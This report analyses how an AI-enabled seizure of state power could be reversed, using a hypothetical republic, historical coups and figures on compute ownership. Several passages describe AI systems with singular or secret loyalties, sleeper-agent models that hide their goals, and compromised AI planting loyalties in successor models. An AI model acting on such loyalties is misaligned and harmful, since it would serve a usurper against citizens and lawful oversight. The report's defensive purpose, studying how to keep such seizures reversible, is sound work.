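# Assets that must stay distributed to keep an AI-enabled power grab reversible

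## What is an AI-enabled power grab, and what would it take to reverse one?

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group, using artificial intelligence to do work that once needed many willing people. The idea comes from the study of coups, in which soldiers or other members of an elite take over a government by force or the threat of force. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, published by the research group Forethought. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the limits set by courts, elections and the legislature until nobody can stop them. Executive coups are harder to date because much of the work can be legal. This probably also makes them harder to counter, since officials may not agree on when their duty to obey ended.

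In this report, the controller is whoever seizes power, and the restoring coalition is everyone trying to undo the seizure, whether officials, officers, firms, citizens, or foreign governments. Reversal means removing the controller and restoring lawful government after the seizure has begun to succeed. Stopping a plot before that point is prevention, which is a different problem.

### A hypothetical case

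Estmark is a hypothetical republic of twenty million people. Its army has replaced about a third of its soldiers with autonomous drones and ground robots, and its ministries use AI agents from a single domestic company to collect taxes and pay pensions. In March the president loses an election, then seizes power. She blames a foreign cyberattack for the result, declares an emergency, and orders the drones, which her office controls directly, to surround parliament and the main broadcaster. Most civil servants in the capital stay home in protest, but the agents keep collecting taxes and paying pensions without them.

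Consolidation takes up the spring and summer, as the president removes the people who could still take power back. She replaces judges, retires infantry commanders, freezes the opposition's bank accounts and cuts off its access to AI. Entrenchment would come later, perhaps after years, once nobody outside her circle could run the power grid, pay a public employee or field an armed unit without systems that obey her. So removing her would be practically impossible. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe this end state as an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

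Her opponents are the speaker of parliament, who has reached a northern port with some of the members; one infantry commander, who ignored his retirement letter; the directors of a regional bank; a few dozen grid engineers; and the governments of two neighbouring countries. They have a chance only until she has consolidated power.

A successful seizure concentrates power but does not yet make it permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point and adds that anyone who predicts permanence has to explain why the available means of correction fail. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, likewise sees a possibly long path from a grab over one institution to control of all the important decisions, since no government today makes all of them and Estmark's neighbours, for example, still have their own armies and banks.

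The path could be short, though, for two reasons. First, emergency powers tend to persist. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that AI systems a state deploys in a crisis, such as expanded predictive policing, can make exceptional authority routine unless the law forces them to lapse. Second, many regimes have loosened because their human supporters aged, quarreled or changed their minds. A regime with an AI workforce could avoid this by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal model and continually replacing its workers with fresh copies, a possibility *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises in its discussion of how values might become locked in.

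### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers have always needed other people to fight, process orders, work and fund the government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and put down uprisings. Those supporters can desert, and past coups have sometimes collapsed because they did. Stead and Hobbs add that ordinary people have also had some leverage over those who govern, through their labour, spending, military service and cooperation with officials.

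A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and productive. 80,000 Hours worries that this reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. Forethought compares the result to the "resource curse", in which governments that get their income directly from natural resources often become less accountable to the public.

AI could remove each of these dependencies, though probably not at the same speed. A software agent can take over a tax inspector's files long before a robot can replace an infantryman on patrol. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which might fall below $1 with mass production. It adds that robots still need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

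But the controller does not have to automate everything. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, where the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. In Estmark, a third of the army was enough. The ministries can then run without staff, so strikes lose much of their force, and the president can start replacing even the allies who helped her. This last step has no good precedent, because a ruler whose staff are all machines does not face the threats that a junta's members can usually make against one another.

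Power might not concentrate this way, and 80,000 Hours lists several forces that push against it: competition could put strong AI in many hands, developers who fall behind could catch up, and AI might make governments more transparent. The leverage argument holds only to the extent that AI replaces people in the jobs that give them leverage, and that one small group directs the AI systems that replace them.

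### How far AI had come by late 2026

The Estmark case, and any analysis based on it, assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Forethought envisions systems that surpass top human experts at strategic planning, hacking, weapons development and public administration, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

By November 2026 developers had covered part of that distance, mostly in software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic and concluded that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, and METR credited most of the gain to AI's own help with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most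 of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. AI's judgment also lags behind its coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark charts imply. In robotics, a Google DeepMind model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. Sorting parts is still very far from doing the work of an infantry brigade, so Estmark's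 tax office is much easier to picture than its army.

### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three features of advanced AI that would make a coup easier. Each also makes a coup harder to undo, though their report mostly does not explain why.

An AI system has a singular loyalty when it openly puts obedience to one person or small group above the law. Forethought sketches how an army might acquire such a system partly by accident. As tension with a rival rises, the head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must have robots that obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes follow the head of state. The obvious remedy is to train robots to refuse unlawful orders, but they would then have to judge for themselves what is lawful, and commanders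 may not want machines making that decision in a constitutional crisis. Singular loyalty makes a power grab harder to reverse because conscripts who surround parliament can have second thoughts a month later, while Estmark's drones will stay in place.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one actor's interests. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is a senior executive at an AI company who has the company's own AI systems do the tampering so that no employee sees it. The compromised systems then build the same loyalty into each new generation, until one passes the army's safety tests and enters service. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But Forethought concedes that the deception in 2025 systems was basic and easy to discover, and that detection methods will improve. If detection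 fails, the AI that plans the restoring coalition's campaign or guards its networks may be secretly loyal to the controller.

Exclusive access means that a few people have AI capabilities, such as in hacking or persuasion, that nobody else can match. It can arise if rising costs or self-accelerating research leave one developer far ahead of the others, or if AI replaces most of a company's researchers and the executives keep the strongest models to themselves. Mild forms already exist. Anthropic sped up its own development with unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI gives only approved security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Anthropic's employees and OpenAI's approved customers still share these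 capabilities, whereas in Forethought's extreme scenario a single person commands millions of superhuman systems.

These dangers make each other worse. An executive whose AI staff openly obey him can tell them to plant secret loyalties in AI systems, and if he also has exclusive access to better models, auditors will have a harder time detecting those loyalties.

### From prevention to reversal

Most of the literature concerns prevention. Forethought wants developers to audit models for secret loyalties and share strong capabilities with several independent bodies, and wants governments to divide command of military AI among many officers, all before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on reducing the risk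 of AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who do so full time. No AI-enabled power grab is known to have happened, so much of the case about reversal is inference from the work on prevention, from ordinary coups, and from how particular technologies behave when someone hostile owns part of them.

Preventing a power grab and reversing one also call for somewhat different measures. A procurement rule may stop a president from buying drones that obey only her, but a president who has already seized power can repeal the rule, and Forethought admits that a powerful leader might, while rising, remove many of the safeguards it proposes. A crate of radios in a provincial town hall would do almost nothing to prevent a power grab, but it could matter a good deal in the second week after one. If Forethought is right to expect that many would-be usurpers will be opportunists who act only if they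 happen upon a clear opening, visible means of reversal might also help with prevention by deterring some of them.

Five kinds of asset look most relevant. The first row of the table covers compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) and the models themselves.

| Asset | What it would do in a reversal | In Estmark |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and AI models | Supply AI labour to the coalition | The speaker's staff run a downloaded model in a neighbour's data centre |
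| Armed forces with human officers | Refuse the controller's orders, or resist by force | The infantry commander holds the northern port |
| Money and payment systems | Pay people who leave the controller's payroll | The regional bank advances wages to soldiers and officials |
| Communications | Let the coalition coordinate, and let the public know it exists | Radio and foreign satellite links carry the speaker's orders |
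| Human expertise | Keep the state running without the controller's AI | Grid engineers operate substations by hand |

Expertise is the easiest of these to overlook. If nobody can run the pension system without the president's AI agents, switching them off will stop payments, and many people who detest her will want the agents left on. Stead and Hobbs list this kind of technological dependency as a route to entrenchment.

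Whether an asset would really help the coalition depends on three tests:

1. **Can the controller seize, disable or withdraw it?** Troops can occupy a data centre. A supplier can cancel an account from another continent, and a court in the capital can freeze a deposit without anyone leaving the building.
2. **Does it work without the controller's cooperation?** A neighbour's data centre may lie beyond the president's reach and still be useless, if its software checks a licence every morning with a company in her capital.
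3. **Will it last longer than the coalition needs to organise?** Generators run out of fuel and banks run out of cash. People forget how to do jobs that machines have done for years.

Nobody knows how long the coalition would need. It might take days if the army splits on the first night, or many months if the speaker has to negotiate with foreign governments while much of the country waits to see who wins. The controller may move unusually fast. Forethought expects advanced systems to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, and a president with that help could work through her list of judges and officers far faster than a committee of colonels would. An asset that takes six weeks to bring into use may therefore be ready only after the controller has consolidated power, even if it scores well on other criteria.

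An asset can have many owners and still fail the tests. Suppose Estmark bought its drones from four manufacturers, each with its own factory and shareholders, but all four licensed the software that pilots the drones from the same AI company. No one manufacturer could turn the whole fleet on parliament, but an executive at the AI company could subvert every drone in the country, and so could a president with a hold over that executive. Estmark's drone supply has nominal dispersal, which means only that it has many owners. Effective dispersal would require that no single actor could seize, disable or withdraw all four manufacturers' drones. The AI company is a shared dependency, meaning a supplier, network, law or person on which several apparently separate holders all rely. Forethought raises the same weakness and recommends that several AI projects, as well as several manufacturers, supply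 a country's military systems.

Civilian institutions already have this problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that many companies could fail together, citing a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. In Estmark, the regional bank, the port authority and the speaker's office might each have chosen an AI supplier independently, and all three could still lose service on the same afternoon.

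## What made past seizures of power fail or collapse?

The closest evidence on what it takes to reverse an AI-enabled power grab comes from ordinary coups that collapsed. In Berlin in March 1920 and in Moscow in August 1991, plotters seized the capital within hours but held it for only a few days. The Berlin coup failed because hardly anyone would run the government for the plotters, and the Moscow coup failed because soldiers would not storm the parliament.

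### Berlin, March 1920

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, and the new republic began to disband the Freikorps, volunteer units of ex-soldiers and civilians. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, refused to accept this. On 10 March he demanded that President Friedrich Ebert call elections, keep two naval brigades and put him in command of the whole army. *Vor 100 Jahren probten Rechtsextremisten den Staatsstreich in Berlin* (Conrad, 2020) recounts that the defence minister, Gustav Noske, then dismissed Lüttwitz and issued arrest warrants for several of his allies, including Wolfgang Kapp, an East Prussian official. The warrants came too late to stop the plot, but they frightened its chief organiser into leaving the city.

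Early on 13 March a brigade of 5,000 men marched on Berlin. Noske wanted to fight, but all except one of his generals advised against it, because, in General Hans von Seeckt's words, troops do not fire on troops. Most of the cabinet fled, first to Dresden and then to Stuttgart, and Kapp declared himself chancellor that morning.

In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)*, Brecht recalls working in the chancellery during the putsch. He remembered how unconvincing the 1918 revolutionaries' decrees had looked without an official stamp, so he put all the chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. A man then came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht answered that he had sworn an oath to the constitution, under which somebody else was chancellor, and left with the stamps.

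As the ministers left, the government's press chief had given Brecht a call for a general strike, with the Social Democratic ministers' names in the press chief's own handwriting. It is unclear whether the ministers had agreed. Sharp and Jenkins, in *The Anti-Coup*, a manual on civilian resistance, say the ministers had not officially approved it, while Conrad thinks they did call the strike and later lost their nerve. The main union federation joined the same day, and the civil servants' and railway unions joined the next day. By Monday 15 March, Berlin had no electricity, gas or running water, according to the online archive German History in Documents and Images. Kapp threatened strike leaders and pickets with death but could not get the city running again.

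Kapp could not staff or fund a government. Qualified people turned down his ministries, and officials ignored his orders. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused him money on the ground that he was not on the list of people approved to sign for state funds. On 17 March Berlin's Security Police, whose neutrality the plotters had arranged beforehand, demanded that he resign, and he fled to Sweden. His soldiers marched out the next day through a jeering crowd and shot dead about a dozen people, according to *The Kapp Luettwitz Putsch in Berlin 1920* (German History in Documents and Images).

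Brecht gives equal credit to the shallowness of the plot, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most senior officials. He was a senior official himself, and The Weimar Republic's *March 1920*, a historical association's timeline, describes the ministries' strategy less flatteringly as "wait-and-see". Both descriptions could be right, since officials who did nothing until they knew who had won were still no use to Kapp while they waited. The effect of the Reichsbank's refusal is harder to judge, but it probably mattered less than it would have in a second month, because Kapp fell before his soldiers had much time to miss a payday.

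Sharp and Jenkins present Berlin as a victory for nonviolent resistance in which several hundred people died. But workers in the towns around the capital also seized weapons and fought, and a workers' army of 50,000 or more fought in the Ruhr, the industrial region in the west. Conrad cites the historian Klaus Gietinger's estimate that at least 2,500 people died across Germany. Ebert's government sent Freikorps units against the Ruhr workers, along with the army that had refused to defend it. The government had regained its ministries within a week, but it still could not rely on its own soldiers.

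### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev, who was about to hand much of the central government's power to the republics. They told him to transfer his own powers to the vice-president, but he refused. The group included the vice-president, the prime minister, the ministers of defence and the interior, and the head of the KGB security service, so it seemed to command every soldier in the country. On 19 August it declared a six-month emergency, banned opposition newspapers and sent armoured divisions and paratroopers into Moscow.

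The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic that June. He climbed onto a tank, declared the plotters' orders unlawful, and told soldiers and KGB officers in Russia to obey him. State television showed his speech on the evening news because the KGB's censor chose not to stop it. On 20 August, with thousands of people guarding the Russian parliament, the plotters planned to have paratroopers and interior troops clear a path for Alpha Group, a KGB assault unit. The heads of the paratroops and the air force refused to take part, and Alpha's commander also refused a few hours before the planned attack. The next morning, after five people had reportedly died, the Soviet defence board voted to withdraw the troops.

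The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup lacked military obedience. Apart from some miners, most workers ignored Yeltsin's call for a general strike, so the coup collapsed without a shutdown like the one that paralysed Berlin in 1920. The plotters also lost the use of units that had not defected, because the defence minister pulled back one division whose loyalty he doubted and the interior minister disbanded Moscow's police for the same reason. Jenkins compiled this account from newspapers, magazines and books of the following months, when officers had every reason to stress that they had refused orders. Still, the planned attack on the Russian parliament building did not happen, and it is hard to see why unless the commanders refused.

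Open communications probably made refusal easier. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, gives a possible explanation that draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh. On Singh's account, soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore have to make each unit believe that the others have already joined, which is why they seize radio stations and announce that they have won. The plotters in Moscow could not keep up that impression. Banned newspapers secretly printed a joint edition, a banned radio station carried speeches from parliament, and television technicians sent videotapes of the news to twenty cities. An officer who wanted to refuse could see that others would refuse too, and an elected president had given him a lawful order to refuse.

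### The theory of withdrawn cooperation

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, built a general theory on cases like these. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that rulers have no power of their own. They get it from people's belief in their right to rule, the number of people who obey, those people's skills and habits of obedience, and the property and punishments at the ruler's disposal. Even punishment needs police officers and jailers, so rulers lose their power if enough people stop cooperating.

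Sharp and Jenkins apply this to coups. Seizing buildings is not the same as governing, so every coup has a period in which the plotters must win over officials, judges, broadcasters and soldiers. During that period, society should deny them both recognition as a government and help in running the country. The advice runs roughly in this order:

1. Before any coup, agree on events that should set off resistance even if nobody is able to give instructions, such as an attempt to abolish the legislature or remake the courts. Name several successors for each national leader, in case the plotters kill the first.
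2. In the first hours, declare the plotters illegitimate, treat their decrees as void and refuse to negotiate a compromise.
3. Keep offices, courts and town halls working under the old law until someone physically removes the staff, then carry on elsewhere. The treasury and the banks should refuse the plotters money and credit.
4. Publish and broadcast by whatever means are left, from abroad if necessary. Befriend the plotters' soldiers and do not attack them, since soldiers who fear snipers are less likely to mutiny.
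5. If the coup survives the first few weeks, give up total refusal, which would wear out the society itself, and resist only on crucial issues while protecting independent institutions.

Sharp and Jenkins are wary of general strikes and would mostly use short ones, to show that people are determined to resist. Plotters first want control of the state and can leave the economy until later, so a strike usually doesn't block their immediate aim. A long strike may also ruin the society it is meant to defend.

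Resistance to a seizure of power works best when everybody can tell who the lawful government is. Brecht notes that officials had an easier choice in 1920 than twelve years later, under Papen and then Hitler, when the constitutional president had himself appointed the new chancellor. Estmark's officials, who had lawfully obeyed their president for years, would also face a difficult choice.

The theory also assumes that rulers need the people who refuse to cooperate. Sharp and Jenkins give the example of soldiers who occupy a railway yard, which is no use to them if the railway workers will not run the trains. In Myanmar the railway workers did refuse, but the army stayed in power.

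### Myanmar after February 2021

On 1 February 2021, hours before a newly elected parliament was due to meet, Myanmar's army detained the country's elected leaders, including Aung San Suu Kyi, and General Min Aung Hlaing took power. Doctors and nurses in state hospitals walked out within days. Teachers, railway workers, bank staff and officials from many ministries joined them, calling their campaign the Civil Disobedience Movement. Trains stopped, and many banks shut for weeks. By May the junta had suspended more than 125,000 teachers, according to the teachers' federation. The strikes lasted far longer than Berlin's but did not remove the generals.

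Myanmar's junta survived the mass strike against its 2021 coup mainly because the army held together. Thousands of soldiers and police officers deserted, but mostly alone or in small groups, and no large unit changed sides. Many soldiers live with their families in army compounds, and the army has its own hospitals, schools and companies, so it could do without much of the civilian state. It also kept the income from natural gas exports and could buy weapons from Russia and China, although the United States froze the central bank's reserves in New York. The junta shot protesters, cut off the internet at night and evicted striking railway workers from state housing. When hospitals and schools stopped working, the strike's supporters often suffered most.

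The resistance to Myanmar's 2021 coup had an elected claim to govern, as Yeltsin did in 1991, but few of his other advantages. Its members of parliament worked from hiding or exile, and in April they formed a rival government that hardly any foreign state recognised. It had no aircraft, little money and no general who could bring troops over to its side. When it called for an armed revolt in September, it had to build a fighting force almost from nothing and rely on ethnic armies with their own aims. Those forces later took large parts of the countryside, but the generals still held the main cities when they staged an election at the end of 2025.

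Sharp's assumption is too broad even without AI, because a ruler does not need everyone's cooperation. Myanmar's generals needed soldiers and the money to pay and arm them, and they could let much of the rest decay. Kapp was in a weaker position. He wanted to take over a working modern state but had only one brigade, and the rest of the army tolerated him without joining him.

### Few cases, and famous ones

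Three coups are too few to settle which asset matters most. Sharp and Jenkins chose Berlin, Moscow and the generals' revolt in Algiers in 1961 because resistance won there, and they acknowledge that it has failed elsewhere. According to the Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace (2010), citizens acquiesce far more often than they resist vigorously. Many coups have succeeded, so a handful of famous failures can show that refusal sometimes works, but not how often. Adding newer failures, such as South Korea's martial law of December 2024, does not remove the bias toward cases where resistance won.

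The plotters also made mistakes that a careful controller would avoid. Kapp lost his organiser before he began, and the Soviet group left Yeltsin free to denounce the coup from the top of a tank. Several kinds of refusal happened at once, so nobody can say whether Berlin's strike would have worked if the civil service had sided with Kapp.

### Which refusals would still work against AI?

None of these plotters had advanced AI. Forethought warns that an AI workforce might make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. In the AXRP interview, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government handed back power after much of society stopped cooperating with it. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might have replaced the people who refused to cooperate. His claim is about what will eventually be possible and doesn't settle how much of a state a ruler could replace in time.

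Kapp lasted less than five days and the Soviet plotters about three. With the tools of 2026, no ministry could install AI agents, connect them to its records and correct their mistakes that quickly. Automation would therefore help a controller mainly if it was in place before the seizure, as in Estmark's ministries.

Clerks would then lose most of their leverage. Kapp's man had to ask Brecht whether he would work for the new chancellor, but whoever holds the administrator's account can just give a tax agent new instructions, unless its developers have trained it to refuse unlawful orders. Brecht's trick with the stamps might have a modern counterpart. If Estmark's systems accept only decrees with a valid digital signature, they would reject the president's decrees once an official had carried off the signing keys. But Kapp had to deal with thousands of officials, while only a few people hold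 such keys, and the president could replace them with loyalists in advance.

Payment software might block such a withdrawal even more firmly than the Reichsbank did, because it checks the list of approved signers every time and soldiers can't intimidate it. But anyone able to edit the list could get the money at once, without having to persuade cashiers. The safeguard would therefore depend on whether the president has power over the people who control the list.

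Analysts, such as the police officers who work out whom to arrest, would probably lose leverage early, because much of their work is reading and comparing records. Sharp and Jenkins's suggestion to take down street signs and house numbers to hinder arrests already looks dated, because this would not delay a drone with satellite positioning for long. Withholding information still works for facts that nobody has recorded, such as who is hiding in a neighbour's attic.

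Soldiers' refusals decided the outcome in Moscow, and AI would remove that obstacle only once machines could do what Alpha Group's men refused to do. Then leaflets and food for tank crews would achieve nothing, and a defence minister would have no reason to pull back a division because he doubted its loyalty. Singh's account would also apply less well, since a machine trained to obey one person would do so whether or not she seemed to be winning.

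Davidson adds that a plotter might need only a small part of an automated army. If 10% of its systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. Something close to this happened in Berlin in 1920, when one brigade took to the streets, the army would not fire on it, and civilians had to stop the coup. Military AI that stays out of politics would therefore not protect a government. Some of it would have to defend the lawful side, so someone must decide beforehand how it should recognise that side.

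People who do physical work should keep their leverage longer than office workers, as long as robots lag behind software. Berlin went dark because people in its power stations stopped working. Partial automation might even give the remaining workers more leverage. If software ran a port's cranes and forty technicians repaired them, those forty could close the port, which once took a strike by thousands of dockers. But a president can guard, bribe or threaten forty people much more easily than thousands, and she would have a strong reason to automate their jobs next.

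Other forms of refusal do not depend on withholding labour. Sharp and Jenkins observe that seizing a school does not give control of education unless the teachers and pupils cooperate. AI could perhaps replace the teachers, but it could not replace the pupils. A controller who wants credibility or foreign recognition also depends on people who can refuse to give it. Their leverage depends on how much she wants it, and Myanmar's generals have ruled for years with very little credibility or foreign recognition.

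## How much computing power must lie outside the controller's reach?

Once AI agents do the work of clerks and analysts, a coalition trying to reverse a power grab can no longer stop the government by refusing to work. It needs labour of its own and will usually have too few people to supply it. AI agents could do some of that work, but the computing power required varies enormously from one job to another.

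In Estmark, the speaker's staff in the northern port would have to defend their networks by finding the flaws in their own software before the president's agents do. They would want to audit any AI system they took over from the president by running it through thousands of staged situations and looking for signs that it still served her. They would need to check messages, since the president could easily forge an order from the speaker telling the infantry to surrender. They would also have to run public services in the territory they held.

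Some of these jobs need little computing power. Suppose the coalition takes over payments to four million pensioners, and an AI agent reads and writes 100,000 tokens (word fragments) a month on each file. That is a generous estimate, because most payments need no thought. If one chip processes 1,000 tokens a second, about 150 chips could do the work. The speaker would need that many no matter how many chips the president had.

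### Running models and training them

All of these jobs involve running finished models, which is easier to spread across many sites than training them. To train a model, a company feeds it enormous amounts of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make it up, until it performs well. A frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands of closely connected chips for months, so a controller could find and interrupt it. Running a copy of a finished model requires only enough chips to hold its weights, so the speaker's staff could keep one copy at a university, one in a bank's basement and one across the border. They would have little reason to attempt a frontier training run in the weeks after a seizure, though they might adapt an existing model, which takes far less compute.

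The same chips can usually be used either to develop AI models or to run them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training and serving its users (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A controller who captured such a company could stop the research and training and use those chips to roughly double her AI workforce, but her AI would then improve more slowly.

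Chip counts can also mislead. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Hardware is probably improving fastest at the work a coalition would need most, so a provincial data centre full of old chips may be less useful than its nominal capacity suggests.

### Who has the compute now

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. Smuggling makes China's share hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

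Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone has around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022.

The companies that build the best-known models mostly use other companies' chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are middle estimates, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI also estimates that the world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, so the five labs together used less than a third. Someone who took over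 a single lab would therefore control a small minority of the world's compute.

AI compute has fewer suppliers than owners. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI (2026). Google is the main exception, with about three quarters of its compute on chips it designed. Huawei is a separate Chinese supplier, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Both Nvidia and Google depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher, since that figure covers all kinds of chips. In cloud hosting, Amazon has 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to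 55% in Q3* (2026).

How much of this lies beyond a controller's reach depends mostly on who the controller is.

| Who seizes power | Compute within reach | Compute that could stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| The president of a small state such as Estmark | Data centres on her territory, and cloud accounts that local firms manage | Nearly all the world's AI compute, if its foreign owners will serve the coalition |
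| An executive who controls the company with the most compute | About a quarter of the world's AI compute | The other three quarters, and any of the company's sites that a government takes from him |
| The head of the US government | The 72% on US soil, plus American firms' data centres abroad, through orders to their head offices | China's 10%, and data centres elsewhere that foreign firms own |

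Estmark's speaker faces a diplomatic problem, because there is plenty of compute abroad and the speaker only has to persuade someone to lend it. A coalition trying to undo a seizure of power in Washington would have a harder task, because most of the world's chips are inside the United States, within the controller's reach.

### Could the controller take it or switch it off?

Soldiers can occupy a data centre on the first morning of a power grab, because it is a large building with a known address and heavy power lines. They do not need to know how to run it, since cutting its fibre-optic cables would deny it to the coalition.

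Placing computing power abroad protects it from soldiers, but not necessarily from court orders. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American cloud companies often build data centres in other countries, and a court in the company's home country could order its managers to close an account in any of them. The paper adds that outside investors jointly own some data centres and that others serve as collateral for loans, so a controller might act through a partner or lender without approaching the company that runs the chips. A data centre owned by a neighbouring state would be safer from such orders than one in the same place run by a company based in the controller's country.

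Suppliers can remotely disable more than cloud accounts, since even chips the coalition owns may need a licence check or security update from the manufacturer. Before a crisis, the speaker's staff could test which of their systems still start after a week without any outside connection. The test would take little effort and would reveal dependencies that a list of owners does not show.

Small installations are easier to power without the grid. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or a little over a kilowatt each. At that rate, the pension service's 150 chips would draw roughly 165 kilowatts, which a large diesel generator could supply as long as it had fuel. A fleet the size of OpenAI's cannot run without the grid, so whoever controls the grid can shut it down.

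Spare parts run out more slowly, but a coalition with money may still be unable to buy replacements. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build AI data centres and that new chip factories take years to build. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the world's total stock grew at the same pace, a coalition that held 5% and could buy nothing more would hold 2% a year later, though it could still process the same number of pension payments.

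### A ratio of 16 to 1

Suppose a controller far stronger than Estmark's president has 80% of the world's AI compute, the restoring coalition has 5%, and the owners of the other 15% have not taken sides. The raw ratio is 80 to 5, or 16 to 1. The coalition is also likely to have older models, since a company under the controller's command would not share its newest ones. An older model needs more compute to do the same work, so the lag makes the ratio worse:

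effective ratio = (controller's compute ÷ coalition's compute) × (yearly efficiency gain)^(lag in years)

The compute needed to train a model to a given standard has been falling about threefold a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If the coalition's models are four months (a third of a year) behind, the lag multiplies the ratio by the cube root of 3, about 1.44, raising it to 23 to 1. If AI-assisted research sped up this decline to sixfold a year, the multiplier would be about 1.82 and the ratio 29 to 1.

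These figures are crude. The threefold gain concerns training, and the compute needed to run a model may fall at a different rate. Having 23 times the AI labour would not produce 23 times the results either, since much of what a controller wants done also needs trucks, soldiers or the cooperation of a foreign bank. She would have to use much of her compute to run ministries and keep the economy going, whereas the coalition could concentrate on a few urgent jobs. At the end of 2025, 5% of the world's stock was about a million H100-equivalents, enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI.

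The ratio also hardly matters for some jobs. Paying pensions takes a fixed amount of compute, and so does checking the digital signature on an order, which a phone can do. The compute needed for an audit grows with the number of systems examined and the number of tests, so the coalition would need no more compute to examine one captured tax agent if the president ran a million copies of it. A more capable model might hide its loyalties better, but then the auditors would need better methods as well as more chips.

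Other jobs are contests, in which the computing power one side needs depends on how much the other side uses. These include AI research, and persuasion if both sides are trying to reach the same undecided officers. Network defence is only partly a contest. The coalition has a limited amount of software to protect, it can read its own code, and every flaw it repairs stays repaired. But the president's agents need only one flaw that the defenders missed, and with 23 times the effort they might find it. The speaker's staff could improve their odds without more chips by using less software and disconnecting whatever does not need the internet. A coalition therefore does not need parity for most of its work, though parity matters a good deal if the contest goes on for long.

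### Spreading data centres and their owners

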